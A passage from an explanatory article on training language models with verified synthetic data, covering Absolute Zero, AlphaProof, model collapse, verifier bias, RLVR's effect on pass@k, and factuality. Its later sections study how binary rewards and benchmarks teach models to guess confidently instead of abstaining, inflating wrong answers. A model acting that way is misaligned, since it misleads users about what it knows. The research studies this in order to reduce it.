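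DeepSeek still needed people to supply the questions. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed that requirement by having one model both set the problems and solve them. Each problem is built from a short program, an input and the resulting output. The solver sees part of this and has to work out the rest, in one of three ways:

- predicting the output from the program and the input
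- finding an input that gives a stated output
- writing a program that fits a set of inputs and outputs

The model proposes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the true output. Each program runs twice, and any whose results vary are rejected. The solver then makes several attempts and earns a reward of 1 for each right answer. If *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for proposing the problem is 1 − *s*, or 0 if every attempt fails. If two of eight attempts succeed, that reward is 0.75. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward when only one attempt succeeds.

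The only example supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged. Training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model from 40.2% to 50.4%. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 selected problems, scored 48.6%. Much of the gain was in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9% to 39.1% even though all the training problems involved code. Larger Qwen models gained more, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from a method that used human-selected problems.

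"Absolute zero" describes only this last stage of training, because all the models had already been through ordinary pretraining. The gains in mathematics also call for some caution, because Qwen models can improve on such tests even with random rewards, and the main comparison did not include a model trained with random rewards.

### Learning from Lean

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, combines AlphaZero's search with the strictest kind of verifier, a formal proof checker. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) first pretrained a 3-billion-parameter network on about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text, for roughly 50 passes. They then fine-tuned it on about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs.

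For the main stage of training, the AlphaProof team needed far more problems than people had translated into Lean. They used a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to turn about 1 million problems in ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements, often translating the same problem in several ways. The team had improved this translator with a method modelled on STaR. The translator wrote many versions of problems that experts had already translated, and AlphaProof tried to prove that each version was equivalent to the expert's. The versions it proved equivalent became new training examples for the translator.

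AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove the 80 million statements. At each step, the network suggested moves and a search procedure explored them, while Lean rejected invalid ones. The network trained on the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted, mixed with some of the human-written steps. Unlike GRPO, AlphaProof discarded failed attempts. A false statement could still be useful because disproving it counted as a success.

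In a test, the translator correctly translated 60% of 50 representative olympiad problems on the first attempt, so about 40% of the translations may have been wrong. Such errors did little harm to training, because if a translation turns the balloon problem into a different problem, Lean can still check a proof of the new one.

Training improved the network. Throughout the main stage, the team tested it on problems it had not trained on, with the same amount of search each time, and its success rate kept rising. By the end, it could solve about 30% of past olympiad problems with only 300 steps of search, a level that earlier versions could not reach even with far more steps.

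At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems by hand, and AlphaProof spent two to three days on each one it solved, far longer than contestants have.

### What a checked proof says about training

Hubert and colleagues ran a final check on every AlphaProof proof with the standard Lean software and confirmed that none used axioms beyond the three built into Lean. That is very strong evidence that the proofs are correct. However, Lean can't check whether a problem was translated correctly, so it mattered that people translated the olympiad problems.

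Lean's check does not show how the system learned to find the proof. Lean would accept the same proof from a person, or from a model trained only on web text. So when an AI system produces a Lean-checked proof of a famous theorem, the theorem is proved, but only a separate experiment can show whether training on checked data made the difference.

The olympiad result is not such an experiment, because it depended on more than the main training stage. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. During the contest, the system also generated many variations of each hard problem, tried to prove them, and trained on the successes.

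A benchmark of past olympiad problems gives a better idea of what that last step contributes. AlphaProof solved 33.2% of them with two minutes of search on one of Google's AI chips, and 43.7% with 12 hours. Training on variations raised the score to 53.9% with the equivalent of 50 days on one chip for each problem, and to 58.3% with 500 days. Some of the gain probably came from the extra computing, since even the 50-day version used 100 times as much as the 12-hour search.

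Automatic checks supplied the rewards for training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and its test scores before and after training show how much it improved on those tests. But no checker examines its answers when people use it, so any particular answer may still be wrong.

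## Do the gains compound over many rounds?

Most of the experiments so far trained a model only once, so they can't test whether gains compound over many rounds. Studies of repeated training show that models tend to lose quality or variety when the synthetic data isn't checked. With checking, they usually improve at first, and the long-run result depends mainly on the verifier.

### Training on unchecked output

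*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which the output of each generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. In early collapse, models lose the rare parts of the original data. In late collapse, their output bears little resemblance to that data and often varies much less.

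The main cause is that every dataset is finite. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's solutions to the balloon problem gives the right answer, 6, and each new model learns from 1,000 of its predecessor's solutions. The chance that none of those solutions gives 6 is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happens, a model that copies its data perfectly will never write 6, and neither will any of its successors. Over enough rounds, chance eliminates every answer except one. Real models also add errors, because a network may be unable to represent the data exactly and training may fit it imperfectly.

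Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens, and trained the next model on the results. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, where lower is better. Perplexity was 115 before training on the real articles and 34 after.

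When no original text was kept, perplexity rose in later generations. In an earlier version of the paper, it levels off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's perplexity, according to *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025). The later models were worse than the first but still far better than before training. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

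### Keeping the earlier data

New web pages usually join old ones rather than replace them, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared adding to the training data in every round with replacing it in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size, and they trained a new model either on that collection alone or on the original stories and all the collections generated so far.

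Loss on unseen original stories rose from round to round when new synthetic data replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated. The accumulating models had more training data, so the team also tried replacing the stories with ever larger synthetic sets. Quality still declined, though more slowly.

For a simple linear model, the difference comes down to two sums. If each dataset replaces the last, every round adds the same amount of error, so the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulates, the error added in round *i* shrinks as 1/*i*², and

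1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

never exceeds 1.65. With ever larger but purely synthetic datasets, the terms shrink only as 1/*i*, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows slowly without limit.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image generators on photographs of faces. The generators got worse even with accumulated data, although much more slowly than without accumulation. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. Accumulation also requires training sets that keep growing. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) accumulated real and synthetic data but trained each generation on a sample of fixed size, and found a slow decline.

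### A dispute partly about definitions

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a regression problem, where a model learns to predict numbers, as little as one synthetic example per 1,000 can cause collapse, meaning that larger and larger training sets stop improving the model. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word for error that grows without limit over the rounds. The two results can both hold, although they seem to conflict, because an error that stays at 5% forever is bounded but no longer falls as data is added.

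Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term, some of which conflict. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had increased, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought the same graph showed that accumulating data prevents collapse. Schaeffer and Kazdan are not neutral, because Schaeffer co-wrote the Gerstgrasser paper and both worked on *Collapse or Thrive*.

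They don't expect error to grow catastrophically or without limit in models that train on accumulated real and synthetic text. They do expect some rare content to disappear, but they don't know how much or how quickly. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) also rejects the idea that synthetic data inevitably causes collapse. In its analysis of networks of models that learn from one another, collapse depends on whether a model receives data from unstable sources. Even a model that trains only on synthetic data can avoid collapse if its source is stable.

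The averages in these studies can hide what happens in a single run. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that single runs are what matter, because developers can't afford to repeat a long sequence of training many times and average the results. The disappearance of rare content is therefore the more credible danger, and average loss detects it poorly. Avoiding collapse also doesn't mean that gains compound, since a bounded error only limits how much worse the model gets.

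Models trained on raw web text are already training on some model output. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, correcting for errors by AI-text detectors. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited. That share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the previous two years. It reached 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most connected ones, such as the Internet Archive and the European Union's website.

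This resembles accumulation more than replacement, since most pages still show no sign of AI text and archives preserve older crawls. The estimate also counts pages that people wrote and a model only edited. But raw web text is no longer written only by people, and most of the synthetic text in it is unchecked.

### What a verifier changes over many rounds

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study a loop whose verifier may be wrong. Their theory concerns linear regression. The task is to estimate a list of unknown numbers, θ\*, from noisy measurements

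y = x · θ\* + noise.

The first model estimates θ\* from a small amount of real data. It then generates new pairs of x and y, a verifier filters them, and the next model learns from the pairs that remain. The verifier has its own approximate version of the answer, θ_c, which Yi and colleagues call its "knowledge center". It accepts a pair if

|y − x · θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c,

that is, if y is close enough to the value that θ_c predicts. A smaller r makes the verifier stricter, and σ_c allows for noise. The distance between θ_c and the truth is the verifier's bias.

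After one round, the new model's error has three parts:

- **Synthetic variance** comes from the randomness of the generated examples. It shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of accepted examples.
- **Verification variance** is left over from the first model, which had only a little real data. Filtering reduces it by removing examples that lie far from the verifier's center.
- **Verification bias** arises because the filter favours examples near θ_c instead of θ\*.

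A round of training on filtered synthetic data helps if filtering reduces variance more than it adds bias. Even with a perfect verifier and unlimited synthetic data, one round can't produce the exact answer, because some of the first model's error gets through the filter.

Further rounds pull the model towards the verifier's center. Yi and colleagues prove that the average squared distance from θ_c after *k* rounds is at most

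ρ^(2k) × (starting squared distance) + noise,

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. The noise term disappears if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. Without a verifier, nothing pulls the model in any direction. More synthetic data can then limit the damage from noise, but it can't bring the model closer to the truth.

Suppose the truth is 0, the model starts at −1, and each round halves the gap between the model and the verifier's center, with no noise. If the center is 0.3, the model moves to −0.35, −0.025, 0.14 and 0.22 in the first four rounds and keeps approaching 0.3. The table gives the model's distance from the truth for this verifier and two others.

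| Round | Center at 0 (no bias) | Center at 0.3 (mild bias) | Center at 2 (strong bias) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 1.81 |
| Long run | 0 | 0.3 | 2 |

With mild bias, the model is almost exactly right after two rounds because it passes the truth on its way to 0.3. Its error then grows to 0.3, which is still much smaller than the initial error of 1. If the model had started at 1, on the same side of the truth as the verifier, its error would have fallen steadily and levelled off at 0.3. With strong bias, the model ends up worse than it began.

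Developers can't use the verifier to decide when to stop. In the middle column, the model improves by the verifier's standard in every round, moving closer to the verifier's center even when it moves away from the truth. To notice the reversal, developers need a second source of truth, such as test questions with separately checked answers.

A stricter filter changes how fast the model approaches θ_c, but not where it ends up. If an answer key wrongly lists 9 for the balloon problem, the model will learn the mistake faster with a strict filter than with a lenient one. But with a proof checker or a nearly perfect answer key, the bias may be too small to matter for many rounds.

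### Digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues also tested their theory on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They first trained an image generator on only 500 of these images. In each of 40 rounds, a separate network scored the generated images for realism, and they trained the generator again on the best 10% for each digit. They measured quality with Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when quality is better.

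| Training of the generator | FID |
|---|---|
| 500 real images, then 40 checked rounds | 21.17 |
| All 60,000 real images | 17.56 |

Training on synthetic images that a verifier had accepted improved the generator's output quickly before the gains levelled off, while training on unchecked images severely degraded it. The verified images closed most of the gap to a generator trained on 120 times as many real images, but the strongest verifier had itself been trained on all 60,000 real images. Its accept-or-reject decisions passed information from those images to the generator, so the method didn't reduce the amount of real data needed. Verifiers trained on less data produced smaller gains, and the weakest led to an early plateau or a decline.

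The team suggests that the final plateau occurred because the 500 starting images limited the variety of digits the generator could produce, and because the verifier tended to reject unusual ones. A filter that judges images one at a time can therefore cause some of the loss of variety seen in unchecked loops, even while it improves the average image.

Feng and colleagues had found that even imperfect verifiers can prevent collapse, and the language experiment extended their summarisation test to 15 rounds. Yi and colleagues trained SmolLM2-135M, a small open model, on an eighth of XSUM, a set of BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries. In every round, the model summarised the training articles, and the team kept the eighth of the summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. Scores on unseen articles rose in the early rounds and then stabilised. Without filtering,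 scores fluctuated around their starting level and didn't obviously collapse.

This verifier also had the human answers, so neither experiment shows a model going beyond the information in its verifier. The experiments do support the theory's prediction of early gains followed by a plateau. The predicted reversal appears most clearly in the regression simulations, where Yi and colleagues could set the bias.

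### Does RLVR add abilities or only reliability?

Even with a nearly unbiased verifier, RLVR can build on itself only if training keeps bringing new problems within reach. Researchers test for this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

RLVR can raise the success rate for one attempt and lower it for many. In this invented example, training makes one problem much easier for the model and puts another out of reach:

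| | Base model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, chance per attempt | 40% | 90% |
| Problem B, chance per attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 21% | 45% |
| Average pass@128 | 96% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with RLVR outperformed their base models when given one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. This held in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In a separate run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

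Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest GSM8K problems that it had answered correctly, and 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. They conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. But training on a stronger model's solutions raised success however many attempts the model was given, because the stronger model supplied new material.

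Later studies extended the finding. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small Qwen model got wrong with greedy decoding but solved after RLVR. The original model solved all 29, each within 64 attempts. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared 14 pairs of base and post-trained models on tasks that require several rounds of tool use. In a test of finding products in a simulated online shop, a 31-billion-parameter Gemma base model succeeded at least once in 128 attempts on over 85% of tasks, compared with 56% for the post-trained version. Post-training reduced the benefit of extra attempts, by the team's measure, in 36 of 42 comparisons. However, post-training usually includes more than RLVR, and the team gave only the base models extra scaffolding for using tools.

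Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They argue that falling pass@256 can hide new abilities. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 on that problem is almost exactly 100%. More training on the problem can't raise that figure, but it can make the model's solutions less varied and so worsen its performance on other problems.

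Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. When the team updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's level.

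The evidence on scale and training length is also mixed:

- *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that the pattern varied with the task and the size of the model. On problems from the AIME competition, a 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version, but a 32-billion-parameter one never did.
- In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, 2,000 further training steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, using a lenient grader that ignored formatting. This is a genuine gain from longer training, but pass@1 alone can't establish that the problems were previously out of reach.
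- *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a test of 30 problems with 64 attempts each. The base model solved 20 and the trained model 19, and none of the 10 that the base model missed became solvable. The result persuaded the developers to cancel a longer run. They note that they did not try ProRL, a recipe with many more steps and more varied tasks, whose proponents report larger expansions of ability.

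The disagreement is partly about where to draw the line between a rare ability and a missing one. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Some of the "new" abilities in Chen and colleagues' experiment may therefore have been very rare ones. But this rarity also weakens the opposite argument, because an answer that appears once in 1,000 attempts is of little practical use to someone who can't check every attempt.

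Greater reliability can also let a model solve problems that it almost never solved before. Suppose that a proof needs ten steps and a model gets each right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model will complete it about 60% of the time. The model could already do each step, but it now produces many more complete proofs for a verifier to reward. Training on these could make longer proofs possible.

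The evidence suggests that ordinary RLVR on small open models mostly makes existing abilities more reliable and often reduces variety. It doesn't show that the base model's abilities set a permanent limit. AlphaZero reached superhuman play from random settings, so reinforcement learning itself imposes no such limit. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the debate as unresolved and suggests that new behaviour is most likely on problems at the edge of a model's competence. Most of the studies used far less computing power than leading developers do, so they are weak evidence about the largest training runs.

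### Improvement without a stronger teacher

A model can also improve its own pretraining data without a verifier. Researchers at Apple and Stanford developed *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, which uses relationships between documents, such as a scientific paper and the code that implements it. Ordinary pretraining treats such documents as unrelated. The method has three main steps after an initial round of pretraining:

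1. Find pairs of documents on similar subjects in the training corpus.
2. Train the model to write the second document of each pair when given the first.
3. Have it write new documents from the whole corpus, then train a fresh model on the real and synthetic text together.

The researchers compared this with repeating the same real text and with training on much more real text. All three models in each row of the table trained on the same total number of tokens. The figures are average accuracy on six question-answering tests.

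| Model size and training length | Repeated real text | With synthetic text | With much more real text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B parameters, 200 billion tokens | 47.7% | 50.0% | 53.2% |
| 3B parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 55.4% | 56.2% | 57.1% |
| 6B parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 58.3% | 59.6% | 60.6% |

The synthetic text gave 42% to 58% of the benefit of the extra real text. In the first row, the last model had 200 billion unique tokens and the others had 10 billion. In the longer runs, it had 482 billion and the others had 50 billion.

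No larger language model wrote or graded the text, so the gain can't come from a stronger teacher. A small pretrained model from the Qwen family did provide some outside help by finding the matching documents. The comparison also leaves out the computing used to write the synthetic text. That computing made relationships already in the data easier to learn.

An automated fact-checker found at least one factual error in 15.1% of synthetic documents from the smallest run, 8.7% from the longer run at the same model size and 6.5% from the larger model, compared with 1.8% of real documents. Question-answering scores still improved, but over repeated rounds a later generator could learn these errors and add its own.

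The falling error rate supports one premise of compounding, that better models write better data. But the researchers ran only one round. They did not use the improved model to write a second corpus and train a third model, so the experiment can't show whether the gain would repeat. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a Stanford thesis by one of the method's lead developers, describes the work as part of "a small step" towards systems that improve themselves continually.

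### Steady progress and accelerating progress

A model can keep improving each round while its gains shrink. Suppose each round's gain is *q* times the previous one. If the first round adds 4 points and *q* is 0.5, the next rounds add 2, 1 and 0.5, and the total gain never exceeds 8 points. If *q* is 1, every round adds 4 points. Progress accelerates only if *q* is greater than 1. "Compounding" can refer to any of these cases, but the boldest predictions about self-improvement depend on the last one.

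In Yi and colleagues' theory, gains shrink even with a perfect verifier. Each round removes a similar share of the remaining error, so in their numerical example the model gains 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.13. Gains also shrank in Zhang's five-round experiment with step checking. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by 3.7 points in the first round and by an average of 1.7 in the next four. The first round removed 19% of the remaining mistakes and the later ones about 13% each, so the slowdown isn't only due to scores flattening as they approach 100%.

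RLVR can also run out of useful problems, since GRPO needs a mix of passes and failures on each problem. In Oh and colleagues' shopping test, the share of tasks with mixed results over 128 attempts fell from 87.6% for the Gemma base model to 30.0% after post-training. The post-trained model passed every attempt on 26.0% of tasks and failed every attempt on 44.0%, up from 12.4%. Further training on the same tasks would therefore gain little or nothing from most of them.

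A supply of new problems can delay this slowdown, as in Absolute Zero and AlphaProof, but neither system provides evidence that each equal increase in computing brings a larger gain than the last.

To test whether the gains accelerate, researchers would need to run several complete rounds with the same computing budget, a verifier of known accuracy, and new test problems that get harder as the models improve. They would also need to measure pass@k and the variety of the output, since pass@1 can rise while the range of solutions shrinks. None of the experiments above meets all these conditions. They provide good evidence that repeated training on verified output can improve a model for several rounds, but no direct evidence that the improvement speeds up.

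## Are models trained this way more truthful?

People who call a model reliable may mean any of four things. Its factual claims may be mostly true. Researchers measure this as factual precision, the share of its checkable statements that a reference source supports. It may abstain when it doesn't know, either by declining to answer or by hedging. It may be calibrated, so that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Or it may stay accurate on tasks unlike those it trained on. Training can improve one of these and worsen another. A model that always replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and a model that is wrong 60% of the time is well calibrated if it reports 40% confidence in each answer.

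### Facts inside and outside the source articles

The most detailed test of factual precision comes from *It's All Training*. The PleIAs team picked 500 subjects from the Wikipedia articles behind its synthetic corpus, SYNTH, and asked each model about them. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, split the replies into single statements and labelled each one as supported by the Wikipedia article, contradicted by it, or inconclusive. Precision is the share of statements that were supported, excluding the inconclusive ones.

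| Model | Training tokens | Supported | Contradicted | Inconclusive | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, 600M parameters | 158 billion | 42.1% | 11.0% | 47.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | about 36 trillion | 31.1% | 16.3% | 52.6% | 65.7% |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | about 5 trillion | 27.3% | 8.0% | 64.7% | 77.4% |
| SYNTH, 13B (1B active) | 50 billion | 46.0% | 10.3% | 43.6% | 81.7% |
| OLMoE, 7B (1B active) | about 5.1 trillion | 33.1% | 7.0% | 59.9% | 82.6% |

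The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The smaller SYNTH model was far more precise than Qwen3-0.6B, despite training on less than 1% as much text. The larger SYNTH model tied with OLMoE, which trained on web text, on precision, although the articles supported more of what the SYNTH model wrote. Precision leaves out inconclusive statements, which may be true or false and made up about half of most models' output.

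This test favours SYNTH because the subjects come from its own sources, which the pipeline used many times. The team therefore repeated the test on 600 Wikipedia articles outside the corpus, with a similar mix of popularity and subject type. A judge model sorted the replies into attempts and abstentions, and the precision figures cover only the attempts.

| Model | Subjects | Abstained | Precision when answering |
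|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, 13B | In the source articles | 19.8% | 81.8% |
| SYNTH, 13B | Outside them | 66.8% | 61.7% |
| OLMoE, 7B | In the source articles | 0.8% | 82.7% |
| OLMoE, 7B | Outside them | 7.2% | 81.1% |

On the outside subjects, the SYNTH model's attempts contained 960 supported statements and 596 contradicted ones, compared with 10,581 and 2,459 for OLMoE. The SYNTH model made about a quarter as many contradicted statements as OLMoE, but less than a tenth as many supported ones.

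Repeated practice on SYNTH's small collection gave the model accurate recall of it, but SYNTH left out many subjects that OLMoE's web text covered. This depth may suit an assistant that answers from one company's manuals, but a general assistant needs breadth. Developers can add depth in a new field if they have sources for it. When the PleIAs team trained its 600-million-parameter model further on synthetic text about telecommunications, the supported share of the model's statements about technical standards rose from 21.5% to 38.8%.

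The SYNTH model abstains partly because the team designed 20% of its training questions to call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge. They included these because a corpus of only confident answers would teach a model to answer everything. The model's abstentions only roughly match what it was trained on. It abstained on a fifth of the subjects in its training data and attempted a third of the subjects outside it, where 38% of its checkable statements were wrong.

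SYNTH models also write symbols for certainty and doubt in their reasoning. When symbols of doubt dominated, the share of the 13B model's statements that were supported fell from 50% to 41%, so the symbols give some indication of accuracy. They gave no indication of it in the smallest model, which has 56 million parameters.

These results don't measure how much a verifier helps, because the PleIAs team describes no check on SYNTH's answers. The precision test also leaves out the matched models the team trained on Wikipedia and educational PDFs, so differences in model design may explain part of SYNTH's lead over Qwen3-0.6B.

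### A judge during pretraining

Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, put a verifier into pretraining itself. For factual accuracy, their method, called Self-Improving Pretraining, works as follows:

1. The model reads part of a web document and writes 16 possible continuations, each 128 tokens long.
2. A judge, the open model GPT-OSS-120B, compares each continuation with the real one. It gives 1 point if it finds no false statement, 0.5 if there may be one and 0 if there definitely is one, and the team adds a score for general quality.
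3. Training makes the highest-scoring continuation more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely.

Applying this method to a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters that had already been through ordinary pretraining raised its average score on factuality tests from 42.3 to 57.6, a relative gain of 36.2%. Further ordinary pretraining raised the score to 44.0, and the method's score was 31% higher than that fairer baseline. A separate run that rewarded safe continuations raised the average safety score from 76.9 to 91.1, a relative gain of 18.5%. Training for safety did not improve factuality, nor did training for factuality improve safety.

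The verifier here is a learned judge, which gives weaker guarantees than a proof checker or an answer key. It is instructed to treat the web page's own continuation as accurate, though it may also use general knowledge. If the page were the balloon thread, the judge's main reference would be the forum's wrong answer, 9.

GPT-OSS-120B also graded most of the factuality tests, so some of the improvement may reflect bias in its grading. TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, has a multiple-choice version that needs no judge. The trained model's two scores on that version rose from 22.4 to 27.7 (a relative gain of 24%) and from 35.9 to 42.5 (18%). These gains suggest that the improvement is real but smaller than the overall average implies.

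### Why accurate data still leads to false answers

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a language model would still hallucinate even if every sentence in its training corpus were true. The paper defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements.

Their proof links writing true statements to recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the training distribution and half are random errors. A language model can take this test if an examiner counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

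err ≥ 2 × err_test − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is false, err_test is the share of test items it gets wrong, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures a form of miscalibration that ordinary pretraining tends to make small. So when false statements greatly outnumber true ones, a model that can't tell them apart must write many false ones.

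Birthdays are a good example because no pattern connects a person's name to a date. A model that has never seen a person's birthday has no basis for choosing among the 365 possible dates. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

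The argument doesn't apply to every kind of fact. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version that holds whatever the quality of the data, but found no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that appear repeatedly or about systematic ones such as arithmetic. The balloon problem follows a rule, so a wrong answer to it must have another cause. SYNTH's results fit this account, since repetition produced good recall of the source articles but couldn't supply facts about anything else.

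Uneven repetition in training data may cause errors even when everything in the data is true. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) argues that a model can rely on an association that was common in pretraining even when the evidence in the prompt supports a rarer one.

Kalai and colleagues consider hallucination avoidable after post-training. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. They argue that hallucination persists because most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right has a better expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know".

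They propose that tests should state a confidence target *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. For a model whose answer has probability *q* of being right, the expected score is

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *q* is greater than *t*. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so guessing pays only for a model that is more than 90% likely to be right.

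### Training that pays only for right answers

RLVR usually has the same flaw as these tests. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn the same reward, the model will learn to guess, even if the verifier is always correct.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) isolated this effect by changing only the reward for abstaining. Both versions of the reward gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The binary version also gave −1 for "I don't know", while the ternary version gave 0. The table shows averages over four question-answering benchmarks for Llama 3.1 8B, with and without retrieved documents.

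| Documents | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| No | Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| No | Ternary reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Yes | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Yes | Binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Yes | Ternary reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

When the model had no documents, the binary reward increased both right and wrong answers, because the model stopped abstaining. With documents, wrong answers fell because the model learned to find more of the right ones. RLVR can therefore raise or lower hallucination, depending on whether the model can find the answers. The ternary reward produced far fewer wrong answers in both settings, but also fewer right ones.

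Other studies also found that ordinary RLVR discourages abstention. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) tested models on mathematics problems that lacked necessary information. Standard training could reduce the models' abstention rate by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable restored much of the abstention, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

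*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with false premises or missing details. Abstention fell by an average of 24% in two models fine-tuned for reasoning, compared with the models they came from. Those two had learned by imitating written-out reasoning, so the stronger evidence about RLVR comes from Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. The RLVR stage reduced its abstention.

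Kirichenko and colleagues also found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining, whereas *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that larger reasoning models tended to do better. Both studies are from 2025, so they provide little evidence about the latest models.

### Matching confidence to accuracy

To measure calibration, researchers usually group answers by the model's confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The average gap is the calibration error, and 0 is perfect.

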